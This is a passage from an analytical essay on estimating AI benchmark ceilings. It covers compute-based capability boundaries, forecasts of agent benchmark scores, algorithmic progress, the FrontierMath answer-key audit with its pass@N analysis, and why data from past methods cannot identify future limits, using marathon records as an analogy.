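Suppose *y*₀ = 0.10, *L* = 0.60, *a* = −46 and *β* = 2. The boundary is then 17% at 10²² operations, 40% at 10²³, 63% at 10²⁴ and 69% at 10²⁵, and it never passes 70%. The 63% is a ceiling for models trained with 10²⁴ operations, and the data around that point can support it directly. The 70% is a ceiling for any amount of compute, and it is as hard to estimate as the asymptotes in the previous section.

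Zhang and colleagues round off the corner in the penalty to make it easier to minimise, but this pushes the estimated boundary up. With their settings, the rounding has the same effect as adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 points to every score. If the real scores at some level of compute have a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated boundary is two or three points too high.

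### Boundaries that held and one that moved

To test the boundaries over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the three quarters up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models in the next scored above it. The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, fitted to all periods together, and the result of the test.

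| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Test on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Newer models broke through |

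"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. This is good evidence that newer models were not exceeding the boundary in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that the boundary was in the right place, because a boundary far above every model would have 100% of them below it, only two points from the target.

A later test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the boundaries were somewhat high. It covered about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. About 48 of them should have scored above an accurate 0.98 boundary, but on most of the benchmarks, none scored above the old one.

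The pool of base models also changed slowly, which helps explain the stability. Versions of Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, made up 167 entries in the first period and 197 in the last. Because people were still fine-tuning the same base model, improvements in base-model training could not affect those entries. On knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning adds little, and the base models already scored close to the boundary.

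Mathematics is different because post-training matters a great deal there. Base models scored far below the boundary on MATH Level 5, so better fine-tuning had much more room to raise scores without more pretraining compute. Models released after the leaderboard closed raised the boundary mainly at the high-compute end.

All the tests between periods stayed within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they check whether a boundary remains valid over time, but not whether the curve can predict scores at ten or a hundred times more compute. The leaderboard's largest widely used base models have about 70 billion parameters. None of these results supports extrapolating from the flat end of the curve to a ceiling for much larger models.

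Zhang and colleagues also looked at leading closed models with outside estimates of their training compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose clearly with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, showed no such pattern. A boundary drawn against compute means little on a benchmark where compute doesn't predict the scores.

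### The same size of model at different dates

Zhang and colleagues fitted a related model that uses the number of parameters instead of compute and adds the release date. It models the logit of the 0.98 quantile as the sum of a size effect, a smooth time trend, and a term that lets both differ between early and late models. The table shows its estimates for 13-billion-parameter models at the earliest and latest release dates in the data.

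| Benchmark | Boundary at the earliest date | Boundary at the latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Using the early boundary on MATH Level 5 as the limit for a model of this size would have given an error of 91 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly caught up with the best in mathematics, but that large models still do better on knowledge tests. A small model has less room to store facts, which would explain the difference.

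Two differences may explain the rise on MMLU-Pro, given the stable boundary in the earlier tests. Each earlier test covered only the next quarter, while this comparison covers the whole dataset, from 2022 to 2026. This comparison also holds model size fixed instead of compute. By the rule of thumb, a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²² operations to train on one trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ on fifteen trillion. Some of the improvement in small models therefore probably came from longer training, and the estimates can't separate that from better methods.

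### Forecasts from compute and from dates

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training compute, so forecasters often have to use release dates instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores. The one-step method fits an S-shaped curve directly from compute or date to the score, using only frontier models. The two-step method first fits a straight line from compute or date to a measure of general capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score.

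They tried two measures of general capability, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

The backtest sorted 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date. It fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, in percentage points.

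| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the date. Compute predicts the scores of all models better than the date does, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6, because a new model may be small and weak. On the frontier, the date has an advantage because it reflects both larger training runs and better methods. The evidence is thin, since only a few of the 38 models were on the frontier and some of the test periods lasted two months.

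Pimpale and colleagues then used the method that predicts Elo from date, and benchmark score from Elo, to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of security challenges), and RE-Bench (a set of machine learning research tasks on which 1.0 is the level of human experts). They made separate forecasts for models in a simple set-up and for models with the best publicly known software around them.

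| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Date of a high score, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one, a difference of about 29 points with no change in training compute.

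The steep rise forecast for SWE-bench Verified did happen: the AI Index reports that scores reached nearly 100% of the human level in 2025. That figure is a percentage of a human baseline rather than of the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the forecast of 87% was slightly too high or too low. The forecast range for RE-Bench is so wide that no score in 2026 could have contradicted it.

Pimpale and colleagues chose the ceilings in advance, so even an accurate forecast would not be evidence about a ceiling. Their curves level off at 100% on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, which has some faulty tests. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average across tasks of the highest score that the benchmark's makers thought achievable. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the forecasts left out gains from models that reason at length before answering.

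### How algorithmic progress shifts the curve

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated its speed using their single number for each model's capability, *C*. They assume that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. They then found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models.

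If *b* rises by 0.297, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same *C*, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. At fixed compute, progress in methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so on these figures slightly more than half of its progress would have continued with no growth in compute.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Each generation of Llama contributed only four models, and the estimates of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. A second calculation, which followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, gave a factor of about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

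For a capability boundary, a sixfold gain means that a model trained with 10²³ operations next year should do as well as one trained with 6 × 10²³ today. The whole curve moves left by log₁₀ 6 = 0.78 units of *z*. The table applies this gain, and one at the top of the range, to the earlier example.

| Training compute | Boundary today | After a year at sixfold progress | After a year at fiftyfold progress |
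|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 10²³ | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| 10²⁴ | 63% | 68% | 70% |
| 10²⁵ | 69% | 70% | 70% |

The ceiling for a fixed amount of compute can therefore become outdated within a year, mostly in the steep part of the curve. In this example the upper limit *L* stays at 70% only because the calculation treats better methods as equivalent to more compute. A method that let models solve problems they had failed at every scale would raise *L* as well.

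Sixfold progress is hard to see in the four stable boundaries of Zhang and colleagues. Their pool contained many versions of old base models, and their test could not detect a boundary that was too high, so some real progress may have gone unnoticed. Model size may also matter. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method saves about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 75% at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assume the gain is the same at every scale and acknowledge that they lack the data to test this. If Davidson is right, a boundary fitted mostly to small models will understate how much new methods help the largest ones.

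An analyst can deal with a moving boundary by refitting it often. Zhang and colleagues made this less expensive with a method for choosing which models to test. It recovers nearly the same curve for about 20% of the testing cost, and for as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Training compute at the frontier in 2026

Refitting works only if the compute figures are right, and for the leading models most are outsiders' estimates. Anthropic released some information of its own in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including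 some that set new records. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate the company's training compute and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than they expect. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the claim covers only most models.

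Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models. If the true figure is 10²⁶ or less, the guess was at least three times too high. At sixfold progress a year, a threefold error equals about seven months of algorithmic progress. A boundary based on such guesses would be too low, because it would attribute the models' scores to more compute than was used.

Even correct compute totals would not settle where a model belongs on the compute axis, because the same compute can go into different stages of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The differences came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for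 good results. A boundary fitted only against the base model's compute, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, would show these gains as an unexplained rise.

The speed of progress may also have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that a logarithmic measure of loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss can fall because of more compute as well as better methods, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much. Still, the sixfold estimate rests on models released before 2026, so it may be a poor guide to how far a boundary fitted at the start of 2026 had moved by the end of the year.

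## Faulty questions and repeated attempts: the FrontierMath case

The methods described so far assume that the official answers are correct. On many benchmarks some of those answers are wrong, so the best scores level off below 100% however good the models become. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts. Eight months later, Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems.

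### The error ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of the questions on a test have wrong official answers, and a system knows the right answer to every question. It earns full marks on the sound questions, which adds 1 − *e* to its score. On a faulty question it earns a mark only if its answer matches the official one anyway. If that happens with probability *g*, the faulty questions add *eg*, and the expected score is

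1 − *e* + *eg*

The value of *g* depends on the kind of fault. If the official answer is wrong, a right answer can't match it, so *g* is zero. If a question has two reasonable readings and the official answer fits only one, *g* may be about one half. If the question leaves out an assumption that nearly every reader would supply, *g* may be close to one. The earlier ceiling of about 85% for Humanity's Last Exam assumes *g* is zero. If *g* were one half, the ceiling would be 92%.

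A real model can score above this ceiling if it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers, or if it saw the answers in training. A record well above the error ceiling therefore suggests that the answers leaked or that the errors were overestimated.

Scores alone can't distinguish an error ceiling from a limit of the technology. Suppose that *g* is zero and that errors are as common among easy questions as among hard ones. A model that can solve a share *s* of the problems then scores (1 − *e*) × *s*. If *s* rises along a logistic curve towards 100%, the score is

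(1 − *e*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

This is the usual logistic curve with an asymptote of 1 − *e*. Models that really stalled at that level on a test without errors would produce the same curve. The table shows the effect when 43% of the official answers are wrong, the rate that Epoch AI eventually found in the main part of FrontierMath.

| Share of problems the best model can solve | Its score |
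|---|---|
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 56% |

Going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the model's mistakes but adds only about two points to its score. More scores would make the plateau look more certain, but finding its cause requires checking the questions themselves. If several strong models give the same "wrong" answer to a problem with millions of possible answers, the official answer is probably incorrect.

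Other benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, so a score near the apparent ceiling is hard to interpret. Humanity's Last Exam has since released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

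### What FrontierMath asks

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, for which more than 60 mathematicians wrote problems. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answer is usually a large number or a complicated mathematical object, which a program can check. The designers wanted less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. The best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems.

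FrontierMath's main set, Tiers 1–3, ranges from undergraduate problems to small research projects for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to much of it.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Burnham ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 a total of 32 times. He calculated pass@*N*, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in *N* attempts. He reasoned that if a model can solve a problem even once, later models may learn to solve it every time.

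If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Pass@*N* is the average of this chance over all problems. As *N* grows, it approaches the share of problems for which *p* is above zero. When *g* is zero, a faulty problem has *p* = 0 for any model that solves it correctly. The limit of pass@*N* is therefore the share of problems that are sound and that the model can solve, plus any faulty ones on which it happens to match the wrong official answer.

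GPT-5's gains on FrontierMath shrank as the number of attempts, *N*, kept doubling, although earlier experiments on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@*N* rises by the same amount with each doubling. If every doubling had added 5.4 points, as the first did, GPT-5 would have risen from 29% to 100% in about 9,000 attempts.

| Attempts | Solved at least once | Problems | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
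| 1 | 29% | 85 | |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1.5 |

Going from *N* to 2*N* attempts mainly adds solutions to problems that GPT-5 has about a 0.7/*N* chance of solving on each attempt. The first doubling mostly adds problems that it solves about half the time, while the last mostly adds problems that it solves about once in 23 attempts. The shrinking gains mean that GPT-5 faced fewer problems of the second kind. Constant gains would require similar numbers of problems at every level of difficulty, down to those that the model solves once in thousands of attempts.

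Burnham noticed that each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. If that pattern continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing, for a limit of just under 47%. He allowed for gains continuing somewhat longer and guessed that GPT-5 would stop below 50%.

A different pattern gives nearly the same answer. On average, each gain was about 73% of the previous one. If that continued forever, the remaining gains would add up to 4 points and the limit would be about 50%.

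As a check, he picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This rules out a large number of unsolved problems that GPT-5 could solve with more attempts, but ten problems is a small sample. Of the benchmark's 290 problems, 125 remained unsolved. Even if about 30 of those, or 10% of the benchmark, had been solvable within the extra attempts, a random ten would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

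Burnham acknowledged that pass@*N* might be growing very slowly without bound, and that his runs could not distinguish a zero probability of solving a problem from a very small one. His example was a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time, and he would count such a problem as within reach. The model's chance of solving it in one attempt is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. After 132 attempts, there would still be an 88% chance that it had failed every time.

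A software bug also made him run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of the high effort he had intended. He thought high effort might raise the limit by a few points.

### All the models together

He then added every other FrontierMath run that Epoch AI had collected. Together, the 127 runs in the pool had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

| Group of runs | Number of runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved by no other group |
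|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's website | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Other experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 problems, 140 had been solved by at least two groups, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent added the most, probably because it was the only model that could search the web.

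The overlap has two possible explanations, and Burnham's count is consistent with both. The unsolved problems may have been too hard for every model of that generation, or the models may have been solving the same sound problems and failing on the same faulty ones.

Pooling attempts raises human scores too. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* describes a test in which eight teams of strong mathematics students and experts had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, while the eight teams combined solved about 35%.

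To estimate the limit for the pool, Burnham began with ChatGPT Agent. Its successive gains from doubling were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. If each gain is one point smaller than the last, the next ones are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. GPT-5's remaining half point brings the total to about 7. He had no comparable series for the other models, so he assumed that they too had 6 points left. He also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, which makes the estimate as high as possible:

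57% + 7% + 6% = 70%

Burnham called this step guesswork, and its weakest part is the series for ChatGPT Agent. A constant ratio between gains fits that series of four as well as a constant difference does. If each gain is 83% of the one before, the gains are 6.9, 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 points, and the remaining gains add up to 20 points instead of 6. ChatGPT Agent's own limit would then be 69%, and the limit for the pool could be much higher than 70%. Erdil and Sevilla had the same difficulty with short series of records.

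He also allowed for faulty problems. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Burnham used 10% to be safe. That left about 20% of FrontierMath as sound problems that existing models probably could not solve.

In the terms of the first section, he was estimating the endpoint only for the models that existed in October 2025, and he expected later models to exceed it. If those models gained mainly on the 57% of problems that some model had already solved, he proposed interpreting this as greater reliability. He would count gains on problems that no model had solved as a real advance in ability.

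### The audit

There had been warnings about the official answers. Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. According to systems-analysis.ru, two of the 35 problems in the sample had wrong answers, six lacked a necessary assumption, and two were too easy to guess.

Two wrong answers in 35 give a 95% range of roughly 2% to 19%, so an unlucky sample cannot explain a later figure above 40%. Adding the six problems with missing assumptions raises the estimate only to 23%. The reviewers probably missed many faults. A reviewer who doesn't spend hours or days solving a problem can easily overlook a small mistake in it.

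Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes its January 2026 repairs to two Tier 4 problems that had affected scores. One problem had a faulty checking program, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had already answered it correctly. The other was misstated. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of a public sample problem, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

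By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced this and said that most of the flags were probably valid, but that people would check them before any new scores came out. After that check, the figure rose to 42%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the result of the audit, published on June 12, 2026.

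| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems in the corrected version | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed about the same. An error ceiling would have this effect, since it compresses all the scores without changing their order.

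Before the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and scored 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best FrontierMath result at 94% by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4.

OpenAI has access to the problems, so its models may have learned the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI had withheld some problems entirely, it solved 55% of those and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only OpenAI has this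 access, so the access can't explain the 87% for Anthropic's model.

High scores also limit how many errors can remain. If *g* is close to zero, a model that hasn't seen the answers can score 94% only if no more than about 6% of the official answers are still wrong. The corrected version of Tiers 1–3 must therefore have far fewer errors than the original.

### The solved problems and the sound ones

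By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit left 172 of 300 problems unchanged, which is also 57%. These matching percentages do not establish that the models had already solved every sound problem or that Burnham's cap was due entirely to faulty answers.

The two percentages don't show this, because they may describe different problems. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the original Tiers 1–3 at 43%, and uses that figure to rescale old scores in its combined index of AI capability. At that rate, about 125 of the 290 private problems are faulty and 165 are sound. The models had solved 165 problems, so for every faulty problem on which they matched the old official answer, one sound problem remains unsolved.

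| Share of faulty problems "solved" | Sound problems solved | Sound problems unsolved | Faulty problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 165 | 0 | 125 |
| 10% | 153 | 12 | 113 |
| 25% | 134 | 31 | 94 |
| 57% | 94 | 71 | 54 |

In the top row, all 125 unsolved problems were faulty, so the models had solved every sound one. In the bottom row, faults made no difference to whether a model succeeded, and more than half of the unsolved problems were sound. The totals alone allow more extreme cases, in which the models solved only about 40 sound problems, but then they would have done better on the faulty problems than on the sound ones, which is hard to believe.

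The top row is unlikely to be exactly right either. In the small review from 2024, missing assumptions were three times as common as wrong answers. A model that fills in a missing assumption as the author intended will match the official answer, even though the audit counts the problem as needing correction. Other faults, such as the one in the misstated sample problem, penalise a model for solving the problem as written. The true share was probably somewhere between the top and bottom rows, but finding it would require a list of which problems fell into each group.

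The audit also changes how to interpret Burnham's 70% estimate of the models' limit. If *g* was zero, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the original version, so his estimate was too high for that version. It looked too low, however, once models began scoring 94% on the corrected one. Burnham had allowed for a 10% error rate when Epoch AI knew of only 2%, but the true rate was more than four times his allowance.

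### Forecasts of the same benchmark

Forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores without knowing about the errors. In a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this believable because models had already solved nearly 70% of the problems at least once.

The writer Benjamin Todd made his forecast in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and said he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%.

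| Forecast | Result on the original version | Result on the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 | |
| Epoch AI: 70% in the first half of 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 87% on June 12, 2026 |
| Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd's forecast was too low on both versions of the test, so correcting the test's errors did not cause the miss. On the original version, the best score passed 32% a year early. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure between the faster and slower trends. He also underrated gains near the bottom of the scale. He now says that on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

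Epoch AI's projection is harder to judge because it was too high for the original version, if 50% remained the best score there, and too low for the corrected version, which came out less than three weeks before the deadline. Reaching 70% on the original version would also have required models to match many wrong answers, because the error ceiling was only 57% with *g* at zero. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 had the same problem.

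The survey predicted the score almost exactly, but its respondents did not know how far faulty problems lowered the highest achievable score, so the forecast was not necessarily right about ability. If none of the successes came from faulty problems, a score of 40.7% meant that the best model could already solve about 71% of the sound ones.

### Errors and better models

Scores from single attempts allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from correcting the test and how much from better models. In an average run, GPT-5 solved 85 of the 290 original problems. If all 85 were among the 165 sound ones, it solved 52% of these and would have scored about that on a corrected test of similar difficulty. The corrections would then account for 23 of the 65 points between GPT-5's 29% and the 94% of September 2026, and better models would account for the other 42.

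If some of GPT-5's successes came from faulty problems, the errors account for less of the rise. If ten did, GPT-5 solved 75 of the sound problems, or 45%, and errors account for 16 points of the rise and better models for 49. Either way, better models produced roughly two-thirds or more of the rise. This assumes that the corrected problems are about as hard as the others. If they were much easier, GPT-5 might have scored well above 52% on the new version.

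Much of the gain from better models can still come from improved reliability. In 2025 it took 127 runs of many models to solve 165 problems, and GPT-5 solved only about half that number in a single run. A later model that solved the same 165 problems every time would score far higher than GPT-5 without solving anything new. There is at least one new success, a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved and no earlier model had. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently used a 2011 preprint to avoid much of the work.

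It is much less clear how much the use of better models raised the cap itself, meaning the number of problems that repeated attempts could ever solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the original version, or 145 problems. If all 145 were sound, it solved 88% of the sound problems in single attempts, close to Claude Fable 5's 87% on the corrected version. That would be consistent with few of the solved problems being faulty. But GPT-5.4 Pro may have been a weaker model than Claude Fable 5. If it matched the old answers on a quarter of the faulty problems, it solved about 69% of the sound ones, which is also plausible.

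A model's scores on both versions would narrow the range. Let *a* be its score on the original, *b* its score on the corrected version, and *m* the share of faulty problems on which it matched the old answer. If the corrected problems are about as hard as the sound ones, then

*a* = 0.57*b* + 0.43*m*

A model that scores 50% on the original version and 80% on the corrected version would have *m* = 10%. If it scored 70% on the corrected version instead, *m* would be 23%.

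The most direct test of Burnham's cap would be to repeat his 32 runs of GPT-5 on the corrected version. GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once on the original. If all 134 were sound, they make up 81% of the sound problems, and pass@32 should rise from 46% to about 81%. If the faults did not affect which problems GPT-5 solved, pass@32 should stay near 46%. A result closer to 81% would mean that the test's errors accounted for more of the October 2025 cap.

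## Why new methods move the limit

Correcting a benchmark's answer key removes a false ceiling, but new methods can still score above the estimated limit. An endpoint estimate applies to the methods that produced the scores, and no calculation on those scores alone can extend it to later methods.

### Two futures with the same past

Suppose scores at time *t* come from a distribution *F*ₜ with endpoint *E*ₜ. An analyst has every score up to today and wants to know the endpoint a year from now. In one future, developers keep using today's methods and the endpoint stays at 70%. In another, someone invents a better method next month and the endpoint rises to 95%. Up to today, *F*ₜ is the same in both futures, so the analyst is equally likely to see any given set of scores in either.

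An estimator is a rule that turns scores into a number, so the same scores give the same estimate in both futures. If that estimate is *a*, its error is |*a* − 70| in the first future and |*a* − 95| in the second. The two errors add up to at least 25 points, so every estimator has an average error of at least 12.5 points in at least one of the two futures.

Reporting a range instead of a number doesn't help. A range that contains the true value 95% of the time, whether that value is 70 or 95, must contain both numbers at least 90% of the time, so it will usually be at least 25 points wide. A new method could also have an endpoint of 100%. A range that allows for this must nearly always extend to 100%, which was already known to be the maximum score.

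In statistical terms, the data do not identify next year's endpoint. This is worse than a shortage of data. The two logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 looked almost alike in their early years, but precise enough measurements could have told them apart. More precise measurements would not help here, because different values of next year's endpoint are consistent with exactly the same scores to date.

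The analyst therefore needs either an assumption about how *F*ₜ changes or information besides the scores. Someone who has read about the new method or seen a laboratory's unpublished results may well know how *F*ₜ will change.

New methods can't lower the endpoint as long as developers can still use the old ones, so a sound estimate of today's endpoint is also a minimum for next year's.

### More data from an old method

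Suppose that method A produces 20 models a year for three years, with scores spread evenly between 50% and 70%. The analyst knows that the scores are spread evenly from 50% upwards and has to estimate only the top. If the endpoint is *L*, the chance that all *n* scores are no higher than *M* is

((*M* − 50)/(*L* − 50))^*n*

If *M* is the best score so far, the 95% interval contains every *L* from *M* upwards for which this chance is at least 5%. The table uses the expected best score for each year. The last column shows the probability of seeing no higher score if the endpoint were 75%.

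| Years of data | Scores | Best score | 95% interval for the endpoint | Chance of nothing higher if the endpoint were 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 69.0% | 69.0% to 72.1% | 1 in 230 |
| 2 | 40 | 69.5% | 69.5% to 71.0% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 69.7% | 69.7% to 70.7% | 1 in 1.8 million |

All of these figures are correct for method A. In the fourth year, researchers introduce method B, with scores spread evenly between 55% and 95%. About five in eight of its models score above 70%, and the best of the first 20 should reach about 93%.

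The interval became a worse forecast as the data accumulated. It narrowed, making the analyst far more confident, but it still missed the new endpoint of 95% by about the same number of points. The endpoint lay about seven interval widths above the top of the interval after one year and 24 widths above it after three. If method A had produced 600 scores instead of 60, the interval would have been a tenth of a point wide and the miss about 250 widths.

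### The men's marathon

In athletics, new methods move the limit over decades. *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, by Einmahl and Magnus, estimates what is possible given "today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws".

For the men's marathon, the study used the personal bests of 1,546 runners. According to Tilburg University, it found that the record, then 2:04:55, could fall by at most 49 seconds, to 2:04:06. A quality score from the study, which Gruisen reports, implies that only about 0.05 runners in another group of the same size would be expected to beat the 2:04:55 record.

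The limit held for about two years. Haile Gebrselassie lowered the marathon record from Paul Tergat's 2:04:55, set in 2003, to 2:04:26 in 2007 (World Marathon Majors, *Haile shatters own world record in Berlin*) and to 2:03:59 in September 2008 (World Athletics, *FLASH!*, 2008). The current record is 1:59:30, which Sabastian Sawe of Kenya set in London on April 26, 2026 (World Athletics, *Ratified*, 2026). The table shows these and some of the records in between.

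| Year | Record | Runner | Compared with the limit of 2:04:06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2:04:55 | Paul Tergat | 49 s slower |
| 2007 | 2:04:26 | Haile Gebrselassie | 20 s slower |
| 2008 | 2:03:59 | Haile Gebrselassie | 7 s faster |
| 2014 | 2:02:57 | Dennis Kimetto | 1 min 9 s faster |
| 2018 | 2:01:39 | Eliud Kipchoge | 2 min 27 s faster |
| 2022 | 2:01:09 | Eliud Kipchoge | 2 min 57 s faster |
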